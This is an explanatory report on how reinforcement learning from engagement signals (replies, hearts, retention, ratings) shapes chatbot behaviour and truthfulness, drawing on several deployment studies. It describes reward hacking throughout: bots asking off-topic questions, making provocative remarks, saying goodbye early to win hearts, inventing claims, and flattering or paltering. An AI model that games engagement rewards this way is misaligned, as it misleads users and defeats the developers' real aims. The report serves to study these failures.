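# Training chatbots for engagement with reinforcement learning, and what it does to truthfulness

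## Engagement, reward and truthfulness: the basic ideas

Training a chatbot for engagement means adjusting it so that people reply more often, talk for longer or come back another day. Developers record what users do, or how people rate the answers, turn those records into a numerical reward, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. The reward usually does not measure whether a statement is true, so researchers worry that a chatbot can learn to hold attention with false or misleading claims.

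Suppose a user asks a voice assistant, "How does a lion sound?" The bot plays a recording of a roar, adds that an average male lion stands about as tall as a piano, and asks, "Which animal do you want to hear about next?" *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations* (Cohen and Boutilier, 2023) describes the Google Assistant feature that the two questions come from. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) gives the piano comparison as sample output from the same system.

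The recording is what the user wanted, and once it has played the user has no particular reason to stay. The user did not ask for the piano comparison, but may enjoy it and ask something further because of it. The closing question teaches nothing about lions, but it probably raises the engagement figures the most because it invites a reply. Cohen and colleagues define conversation length as the number of turns by user and bot together, so even a reply of "no" makes the conversation longer.

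If the chatbot replaced the piano comparison with a made-up claim, such as that lions roar only under a full moon, the log would look the same. A user who knows little about lions would be about as likely to keep talking, and perhaps more likely.

### How a reward shapes what a chatbot says

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each and gradually shifts towards those that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature (the state), switches the heater on or off (the action), and receives 1 point if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise (the reward). At first it switches the heater at random. After many trials, it has learned to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without being programmed to do so. The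 rule it follows at any moment is called its policy.

For a chatbot the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next response. The policy is usually a neural network that assigns each possible response a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the present turn, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Some invented figures show why this matters for engagement. Suppose a complete answer earns 5 and ends the conversation, while a thinner answer with a question attached earns 3 and leads to two more turns worth 4 each. With γ at 0.9 the thinner answer is worth 3 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 9.84, so the policy learns to ask the question. With γ at 0 only the present turn counts, and the complete answer wins.

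A thermometer can supply the thermostat's reward, but no instrument reads off the quality of a conversation. Developers commonly ask people instead, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score r. In the standard version the scores are fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B is

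1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A lead of one point means that raters should choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The chatbot is then trained to maximize those scores, minus a penalty that grows as its responses drift from those of the original model. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, so if raters cannot tell a true claim about lions from a false one, it cannot learn the difference from them.

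Developers can also train chatbots on data from ordinary use instead of raters' judgments. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for Chai Research's character chatbots on signals such as whether the user sent another message.

A reward model can influence what users see without any change to the chatbot's network. In reranking, the system generates several candidate responses, scores them all and sends the top one. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a Google chatbot that did this. After discarding candidates that failed a safety filter, it ranked the rest by

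3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the model's estimate that human raters would give the response that label. Imagine two candidates that both score 0.9 for sensible and for specific. A plain one with 0.2 for interesting totals 3.8, and a startling one with 0.8 totals 4.4, so the user gets the startling one. Truth has no term in the sum; LaMDA handled factual claims in a separate step. Reranking can choose only among responses that the model already produces, and Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point.

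To find out whether a change worked, companies run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to two versions of the product and compare what the two groups do. Random assignment matters because the people using a product differ by time of day and time of year. If the groups are large and randomly assigned, a clear difference in behaviour is good evidence that the new version caused it. But the test covers only what the company measures. If it measures conversation length and return visits, it learns which version people talked to more.

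### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Every reward mentioned so far is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for something harder to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the score that training uses, and call the difference, r* − r̃, the proxy gap. The gap does harm when one response has a higher r̃ than another but a lower r*. In their account, reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards responses that raise r̃ but lower r*.

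This may not show at first. Lambert describes a typical pattern in which performance on the real goal improves along with the proxy for a while, then declines as the proxy keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An animal bot might first get more replies by no longer repeating itself and by answering what the user asked. Once it runs out of such improvements, it can still get more replies by ending every turn with a question, whether or not the user wants one.

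Wang and colleagues point out that a single score compresses many qualities, so very different responses can receive the same value. In their example, a flawed evaluator gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The same is true of the piano and full moon examples. A reward for replies does not in itself favour truth or falsehood, but it becomes dangerous when the false version is easier to produce or more attractive to hear.

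Whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. Irvine and colleagues hold that the inherent goal of a chatbot made for casual conversation is to be engaging and entertaining, so a bot that keeps its user talking with an invented story has met that goal. If a tutoring bot invented a date to keep a student talking, it would raise its engagement score but undermine its purpose of teaching.

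### Interest, approval and truth

People often run together three judgements about a response: whether it is interesting, whether the user approves of it, and whether it is true.

The raters for LaMDA marked a response as interesting if they thought it likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Thoppilan and colleagues treated interest as separate from the ability to draw a user into further interaction. The distinction is sensible because a fascinating answer can also be complete, so the user leaves satisfied.

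Approval is a person's judgment of a response, expressed as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a rater's choice between two answers. People approve of plenty of dull responses, such as a correct train time, and they can disapprove of a conversation that they cannot stop having. An angry user who types a rebuttal has still engaged with the bot. Approval at the time also doesn't guarantee later benefit. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI admits that one update made ChatGPT too agreeable, and says that it is working to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether the user liked an answer in the moment.

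Whether a statement is true does not depend on how people react to it. Thoppilan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The model's first draft praised her work and said she had been one of the artists who inspired Miró. The dates rule this out, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. In a research step, the model then searched for support, found none, and replaced the claim with one from a gallery's website, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. Both versions introduce the claim with "did you know" and would pass as interesting, so a reader who didn't check the facts would have no reason to like the false one less.

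This report uses the strict standard of truth from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of how often language models repeat common falsehoods. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. A claim that holds only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false. "I don't know" counts as truthful, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. For this reason, the test also measures how informative the answers are. Truthfulness differs from honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids asserting falsehoods. If a chatbot repeats a common mistake that it believes, its answer is honest but untruthful.

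### False, irrelevant and withheld

Pressure to engage can make an answer worse even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a user wants only the lion's roar, for a child who is about to fall asleep, and the bot goes on to sharks, sea lions and a quiz. Unlike the invented full moon, everything it says may be correct, but the extra material prolongs the conversation instead of answering the request.

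Or the bot holds something back with a teaser ending: "There is one thing about a lion's roar that surprises almost everybody. Shall I tell you?" The user has to send another message to get what the first answer could have included. If there really is such a thing, the line is true, so a test that counts false statements would not count it.

Leaving out information can mislead users as well as delay them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "paltering" for literally true statements meant to mislead, such as praise for an investment fund's strong past returns that omits its high risks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that reports only true data but always picks the item that best supports what the user already thinks. In both cases every statement meets the strict definition of truthful, but the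 response can still leave a person with a false belief. Experimenters who look only for false sentences will therefore undercount the harm, but they would overcount it if they treated every omission as deception, because any usable answer leaves out nearly everything.

### Why designers want engagement

A chatbot that is as safe as possible by the strict standard is useless. Thoppilan and colleagues describe GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Raters found 70% of its responses sensible, more than for some large dialogue models, but nobody would learn anything from it or return to it. A language tutor with accurate grammar teaches little if its pupils lose interest after two minutes, and a health assistant that bores people cannot pass on its advice.

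People who use chatbots for entertainment or companionship are partly looking for interesting conversation. The Chai app, for example, offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, and a ghost story is no worse for being untrue. When LaMDA's developers set out which claims needed a source, they included claims about Julius Caesar but exempted remarks made in character, such as having baked three cakes last week. Problems arise when users cannot tell whether a remark is in character or a factual claim, or when a companion chatbot makes claims about the user's health or its own feelings.

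Companies also have a commercial reason to optimise for engagement. Irvine and colleagues describe retention, the share of users who are still active some days after their first conversation, as the overall measure that businesses will often aim to optimise. OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because useful things bring people back. That is a fair inference, but habit and loneliness also bring people back, and a count of visits cannot separate these causes. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its chatbot to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about one's wellbeing is. Whether a chatbot meets that standard depends on why people return, which no engagement signal records.

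### The question

Under what conditions, then, does rewarding engagement make a chatbot less truthful, and what have researchers actually measured?

Rewarding engagement probably does not always favour deception. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026), a mathematical model of an emotional support chatbot that gains whenever the user engages, finds that the chatbot benefits from a false report only when an accurate one would drive the user away. The model idealises both the chatbot and the user. Cause and effect are harder to separate in records of real use. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations tended to continue for longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. Such claims may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted the claims.

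To separate those explanations, researchers need to start from one model, change only the reward, and check the resulting statements against known facts. Cohen and colleagues and Irvine and colleagues each compared versions of a chatbot on real users. Both teams report how users behaved, and Cohen and colleagues also report how the bot's own habits changed, such as how often it ended a turn with a question. Neither team reports whether the bot's statements were true.

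## How user behaviour becomes a reward, and how the choice of signal changes what the bot says

Companies usually log their chatbots' conversations, so they can build an engagement reward without paying people to rate responses. Developers label each bot turn by what the user did next, train a model to predict that label, and use its predictions to select responses or train the bot. The choice of label strongly affects what the bot says. Rewarding replies has produced a chatbot that asks more questions and makes more controversial remarks, while rewarding heart reactions has produced one that says goodbye too early.

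### From log to label

Suppose the animal bot asks, "Which animal do you want to hear about next?" The user types "no thanks", closes the app, and opens it again the next morning. If the developers count any reply as a success, the bot's question gets the label 1. If they count only replies of five words or more, it gets 0. If they count return visits, it gets 1.

Irvine and colleagues turned the Chai app's logs into 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a bot response, and tried several rules for labelling those responses. One rule counted a response as engaging if the user sent at least K further messages, so with K = 1 any reply was enough. Another counted a response as good unless the user pressed the button to regenerate it. They also tried star ratings from one to four, which the app requested for 5% of responses.

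### Training a model to predict the label

Write x for the conversation so far and y for the bot's response. For a yes/no signal, the network produces a raw score u(x, y), and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts it into a probability p = σ(u(x, y)). If s is 1 when the user gave the signal and 0 otherwise, the training loss, known as binary cross-entropy, is

L = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)].

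For raters' choices between two responses, developers use the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the preference probability introduced earlier. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, it is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where r is the reward model's score. It is small when the chosen response already has the higher score.

A network might score an answer about lions 1.4 if it ends in a question and 0.4 if it doesn't. If the scores predict whether the user replies, they mean an 80% and a 60% chance of a reply. For the answer with the question, the loss is −log 0.80, or 0.22, if the user replies. If the user leaves, the loss is 1.62, and training lowers the score. If the scores are Bradley-Terry scores, which predict which of two answers a rater prefers, only the difference between them matters. A difference of 1.0 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers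 the version with the question. The loss is 0.31 if the rater does and 1.31 if not.

Over many examples, cross-entropy is lowest when p matches how often the signal occurs. If users reply to a kind of response seven times in ten, the best p is 0.7. The reward is therefore an estimate of what users will do.

Logs seldom contain pairs of responses to the same prompt, because each user normally sees only one. This makes it hard to tell whether a user reacted to the response, their own prompt or something earlier in the conversation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much the lack of pairs matters using a public set of paired preferences. They kept one response at random from each pair, labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not, and trained a model on these labels with cross-entropy. It picked the preferred response only 3%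 less often than a model trained on full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. The lack of pairs is therefore probably a smaller problem than the difficulty of knowing what user signals mean. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, found the signals from Meta's character chatbots too noisy to use as more than an auxiliary reward.

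Developers can use the trained reward model's score to rerank candidate responses or to reward the chatbot during reinforcement learning. Irvine and colleagues reranked responses, while Han and colleagues retrained the chatbot.

### What else can trigger a signal

Each common signal has a plausible link to quality, but other things can trigger it too.

| Signal | Why developers use it | What else can trigger it |
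|---|---|---|
| Reply | The user wanted to continue | A complaint, a correction, an incomplete answer, an unrelated request |
| Long reply | The user put effort into the conversation | An angry tirade, pasted text |
| Positive sentiment in the reply | The user was pleased | Politeness, or praise for an answer that the bot should have refused to give |
| Regeneration (counts against the response) | The user was dissatisfied | Curiosity about another version of a story |
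| Thumbs-up or heart | The user approved | A warm tone, flattery, a friendly goodbye |
| Return visit (retention) | The product was useful or enjoyable | Habit, loneliness, changes elsewhere in the app |

Replies are the easiest signal to collect, but they are a weak measure of satisfaction. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 82% gave no explicit feedback on the previous response, 17% gave negative feedback and 1% gave positive feedback. A reward for any reply would count all of these messages as successes, including the complaints.

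Conversation length is also an ambiguous signal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that after the fifth turn, 83% of user messages in WildChat were renewed attempts at the same request, with some feedback on what was wrong or missing. A long conversation with a general assistant therefore often means that the user still hasn't got a usable answer. In an app for companionship or fiction, it more plausibly means that the user is enjoying the conversation.

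Positive feedback can also be misleading. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. In one of their two datasets, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get round the model's safety training.

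Complaints about correct refusals cause the opposite error. Peng and colleagues found about 572 such complaints among roughly 186,000 training examples, fewer than one in 300, and corrected their labels. When they trained their smaller reward model without that correction, its accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so the model had mostly become biased against refusing.

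Developers also have to interpret what it means when a user takes no action. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use copying as their example and write the observed signal as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the response and T is 1 if the user was inclined to act on that. A user who doesn't copy a response may have disliked it or had no reason to copy it.

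Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of casual chat replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 2% of the chat replies they like. They then copy 40% of all factual answers and 1.6% of all chat replies, so a model trained on the copy log will score factual answers 25 times as high, even though users like both equally often. Wang, Yang and colleagues correct for this by separately estimating how likely users are to like a reply and how likely they are to give feedback when they do. They tested the method on feedback simulated from existing ratings, so it is less clear how well it works on real logs.

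Retention looks like the most meaningful signal, but it takes weeks to measure and is hard to trace to a single response. Han and colleagues therefore looked for a faster signal that correlates with it. Among users of the Meta AI chatbot, those whose share of hearted messages was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These effects are modest. If 20% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 21.3% stay. They are also correlations, and people who like a chatbot from the start may both press hearts and come back.

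### An early deployment: the Chai app

Irvine and colleagues applied the pipeline to a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. They had found that ordinary conversation data made the model's responses bland. At each turn, a much smaller reward model reranked four candidate responses.

Their A/B tests compared this system with the same chatbot without the reward model. The short tests ran for at least twelve hours and compared the average number of user messages per conversation. For labels that did well, they then followed new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 in each group.

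One thirty-day test compared three labels directly. All figures are changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting replies lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. Predicting regeneration barely lengthened them, yet it brought back about twice as many extra users. Each retention figure has an error margin of about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over the regeneration label is uncertain, but both seem to have done better than replies alone. Perhaps a bot optimised for replies keeps people talking with responses they don't especially like. Irvine and colleagues did not report how the bot's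 messages changed, so this explanation can't be confirmed from the experiment.

The 30% gain in retention is relative. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, it would raise that share to about 13%. The abstract reports gains of up to 70% in conversation length, but the largest gain listed for any single experiment is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a differently fine-tuned chatbot. The 70% may combine separate results. A reward model trained on 12 million examples lengthened conversations by 50.9%, and generating sixteen candidate replies instead of four added 13.6%. Compounded, these would make about 71%.

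Ratings were less useful than behaviour. Users gave four stars to 84% of the responses they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. A model trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding responses that people disliked apparently helped more than looking for the ones they liked best.

Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added about 5. The larger effect of data favours companies with many users, since more use gives them more logs to train on.

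Conversation length depended on response speed as well as wording. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every response by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. This is one reason they kept to four candidate responses, since generating more takes longer and costs more.

### What BlenderBot said when its developers rewarded different signals

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined the messages themselves. They used public logs from BlenderBot, an experimental Meta chatbot, with 3.1 million bot turns and as many human turns from August 2022 to January 2023. From these they built six labels:

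- the user replied;
- the reply had at least 20 words;
- the reply had at least 5 words;
- the reply had at least 5 words and its sentiment was positive or neutral;
- the reply had at least 5 words and its sentiment was positive;
- the reply had at least 5 words and expressed joy.

For each label, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the conversation so far and the bot's turn, whether the label would be 1. On test sets balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, the classifiers were right between 60% and 76% of the time. They also tried to predict how many more turns the user would take, or how many more words the user would write, in the rest of the conversation. Accuracy stayed below 60%, so they dropped those labels. A single bot turn is evidently a weak predictor of how long a conversation will last.

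The 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate responses for each test conversation, and the classifier picked one. For each pair, five crowdworkers voted on whether the pick or BlenderBot's ordinary response was more sensible, engaging and friendly. Most labels had 200 comparisons, but the plain reply label, the five-word label and the control described below had 100 each. Separately, GPT-3.5 checked 200 responses from each system for various behaviours, and it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.

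In the table, the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the new response won minus the percentage it lost. The other figures are percentages of responses.

| Candidate chosen for | Win rate | Seeks information | Off-topic | Off-topic and seeks information | Insincere | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 32.5 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
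| Highest probability | +3.0 | 43.0 | 13.5 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Reply of 20+ words | +12.0 | 46.0 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Reply of 5+ words | +5.0 | 56.0 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| Positive or neutral, 5+ words | +8.5 | 60.0 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Positive, 5+ words | +6.5 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 3.5 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
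| Joyful, 5+ words | +9.5 | 49.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Every label increased information-seeking, which includes asking questions, from 32.5% of responses to between 41% and 60%. Much of this increase may come from generating 20 candidates and picking one by almost any rule, rather than from rewarding engagement. The control in the second row used no user signal. It picked the candidate to which BlenderBot gave the highest probability, and information-seeking still rose to 43%.

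With 200 responses per system, differences of around five points could easily be chance. The systems using the labels for any reply, replies of 20 words and joy all scored within about six points of the control, and the system using the label for positive sentiment scored below it. Only the two systems at 56% and 60% clearly exceeded it. Those two also had more than twice the baseline's share of off-topic responses in which the bot asked for information. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have asked slightly irrelevant questions to keep the user engaged.

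The share of controversial responses depends more clearly on the signal. Selecting for any user reply raised it from 17% to 24.5%, while selecting for joy halved it to 8.5%. The rise over the baseline is borderline significant for a sample of this size, but the 16-point gap between the two signals is too large to be chance. Pang and colleagues think the controversial messages may have provoked users into replying once more.

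Crowdworkers did not prefer the responses chosen to get a reply, which lost slightly more often than they won. They clearly preferred those chosen for joy or for long replies, although choosing for replies of 20 words also raised the share of unfriendly responses from 9% to 12.5%. When Pang and colleagues excluded off-topic, controversial, unfriendly and insincere responses, the preference for responses chosen by the 20-word label grew from 43% wins and 31% losses to 47.5% and 31.6%. The signal therefore carried some information about quality, but it also gave the bot an incentive to provoke.

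Pang and colleagues did not measure truthfulness. Their closest measure was insincerity, which covers being deceitful, not genuine or not serious. It hardly changed between labels, and GPT-3.5 judged it from the conversation without checking any facts, so a confidently stated falsehood could easily pass as sincere. Asking more questions might even have made BlenderBot more truthful by the strict standard, since a question usually asserts nothing, while making more controversial remarks might have made it less truthful.

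### Training on heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained Meta AI's chatbot itself on a user signal, rather than only reranking its replies. The signal was the heart that people can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. They built a set of a million examples, 10% of them hearted messages, and trained a reward model with cross-entropy to predict whether a message would get a heart.

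They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3, but the weight on the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, each model generated four responses to each prompt and learned from the selected one, with the usual penalty for drift. An A/B test compared the versions on at least a million prompts each.

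Users gave hearts 9.7% more often with the moderate weight and 28% more often with the high one. The larger increase amounted to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

The training also taught the chatbot to end conversations. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the original to 2.0% and then 2.8% in the two heart-trained versions. In one case, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions ended their messages with follow-up questions about half as often as the original. This happened because users in the training data often gave a heart when ending a conversation, so a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one.

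Reward hacking can therefore happen without making conversations longer. The bot learns to write whatever tends to come before the rewarded signal, such as a question or provocation before a reply, or a goodbye before a heart. This can raise the reward without improving the answer. In this case, the average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the high one.

Han and colleagues noticed that users gave hearts to factual answers they took to be correct, but the reward model appeared to be poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. It still predicted hearts well. Given one hearted and one unhearted message, it ranked the hearted one higher 85% of the time, and across ten versions of the chatbot its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style,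 and advised combining it with separate checks, including one for factuality. OpenAI had likewise used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the 2025 GPT-4o update that it later admitted was too agreeable.

### Learning from what users write

More recent work uses the content of a user's reply as well as the fact that the user replied. If a user writes "that's wrong, lions aren't that tall", a reward based only on replies counts the bot's false claim as a success, while a method that interprets the message can count it as a failure.

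Jin and colleagues turned user feedback in WildChat into training data. They found messages in which the user tried again and gave feedback, which made up 26.5% of all user messages, and had a language model use that feedback to rewrite the earlier response. Each rewrite and its original formed a preference pair. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The training also used a short summary of each user's preferences, drawn from past conversations.

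A second method covered requests that had no useful follow-up. For each request, the model generated 64 responses, and a reward model scored them using the same kind of user summary. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair.

Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model compare new responses with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of the time, and the version trained on rewrites won 52.0%. A version trained on responses regenerated without the user's comments won 46.3%, so the comments account for about six of the 19.5 points gained. In a smaller study with ten human participants, the version trained on rewrites beat the untrained model 72.6% of the time.

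Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the gain over the untrained model shrank to 2.5 points. Raw user comments were too unreliable to learn from directly, so the method still relied on a reward model to filter them.

They came closest to measuring truth in a test on mathematics and science. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems and simulated users who pointed out where the error was without correcting it. After training on the resulting rewrites, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is good evidence that simple complaints can make a model more accurate when the complaints are right. The simulated users were right because human experts had already marked the faulty steps for them, which doesn't happen for real users.

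Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on real users' follow-up messages in WildChat, graded from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. For a four-level scale, the model estimates the probability that satisfaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is the sum of these probabilities plus 1, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 would give 2.6. On a benchmark of picking correct answers, their larger model scored 65.6%, against 60.6% to 64.4% for eight conventional reward models. The lead is small, but it contrasts with the heart-based model's trouble with facts. Peng and colleagues think their model did better partly because users complain about long answers that are wrong.

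*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses no reward model. The method gives the model the user's follow-up message and checks how this changes the probability of each word in the model's earlier response. In one example, the user had asked for only "YES" or "NO", the model answered "YES, water is wet", and the user complained. Given the complaint, the extra words become less probable, and training makes the model less likely to produce them next time. The method does not reward the model merely for getting the user to reply. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge and reasoning. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the second score did not improve.

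Researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is. Liu and colleagues trained models on responses that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to address users' complaints. These models mostly did better on a benchmark of short questions than models trained on responses GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch, but they did worse on a benchmark of longer and harder requests.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that part of the problem lies in how researchers judge the results, often with another language model. They planted errors in good answers, such as the wrong software library, and asked models to improve the answers with and without simulated user feedback. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it. A large model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it.

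They then took the cases where the large model had fixed the error only with feedback, and asked a strong language model to choose between the two versions. It chose the corrected one 54.6% of the time. In real conversations the figure was 34%, but the automatic check of whether an error had been fixed agreed poorly with human annotators there, so the planted errors are better evidence. User feedback is most valuable when it contains something the model could not work out for itself, and a language model acting as judge is most likely to miss those corrections.

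## How a Google Assistant bot learned to ask more questions and offer more facts

By 2022, Google had deployed a version of its Assistant's animal bot that held conversations about 30% longer than the previous version. It ended more turns with questions and offered more facts. Its developers trained it on people's ratings of single utterances and did not reward it for replies or length. But the ratings were summed over a conversation, so a longer conversation could receive a higher total reward. Earlier teams had built similar behavior into their chatbots by hand.

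### Hand-written rewards and lists of fun facts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues started from a network trained on film subtitles. Such networks often answered "I don't know" because that reply fits almost any question and is common in the training data. It also tends to end the conversation. To discourage dead ends, the researchers wrote a three-part reward and had two copies of the model talk to each other.

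The first part rewarded turns that were easy to answer. Li and colleagues listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and used the original network to estimate how likely each was to follow a given turn a. The reward was

r₁ = −(1/N) Σ (1/N_s) log P(s | a),

where the sum runs over the N dull replies s, and N_s is the number of words in s. The less likely a dull reply, the higher the reward. The second part penalised a turn for resembling the same speaker's previous turn. The third rewarded turns that fitted the conversation so far. The weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

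Simulated conversations then lasted 4.48 turns on average, against 2.68 for the original network and 3.40 for a version trained only to fit the conversation. The reward explains some of that gain, because it discouraged dull replies and repetition, either of which ended a simulated conversation. Human judgments are better evidence. Judges preferred the new model's conversations to those of the 3.40-turn version 72% of the time and preferred the older version's 12% of the time. When they saw only single responses, they favored the new model by only 40% to 36%.

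The trained model tended to end its replies with a question. Asked its age, it answered, "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Asked whether it played football, it answered, "Yes. I love football!", while the comparison model said no. The trained model's claims about its age and football were false, but the reward did not depend on whether such claims were true, and the enthusiastic answer gives the other speaker more to respond to. Li and colleagues did not count such claims, so it's unclear whether training made them more common.

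A year later, a team in Montreal built MILABOT for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's university competition for spoken small-talk chatbots. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) describes 22 components that each proposed a response and a trained policy that usually chose between them. The longer report, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), explains how some of the components were designed to keep users interested. One opened conversations with a question from a list of 40, such as "Do you have pets?", or with "Did you know that" and a fact. Another searched about 2,500 fun facts for one that matched the conversation. It proposed a relevant fact for a user with two rabbits, the names for male and female rabbits, but an unrelated one for a user who had just named Star Wars as a favourite film, the international dialling code for Antarctica.

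Serban and colleagues wanted the policy to account for more than the next reply. In their example, a user asks to talk about politics. A joke may please the user for one turn, but the bot is poor at political debate, so it will then disappoint them. A short news item may please the user less at first but lead to factual questions, which the bot handles better.

The team tried several rewards, which treated conversation length differently. In one method, users scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, each turn received that score divided by the number of turns, or zero if the user's next message was negative. A 20-turn conversation with a score of 4 therefore received no more total reward than a 10-turn conversation with the same score. Another method gave each response its own predicted rating, from −2 to 2, so each good turn added to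 the total. But the discount factor was at most 0.5, so a reward three turns away counted for at most an eighth as much as an immediate one.

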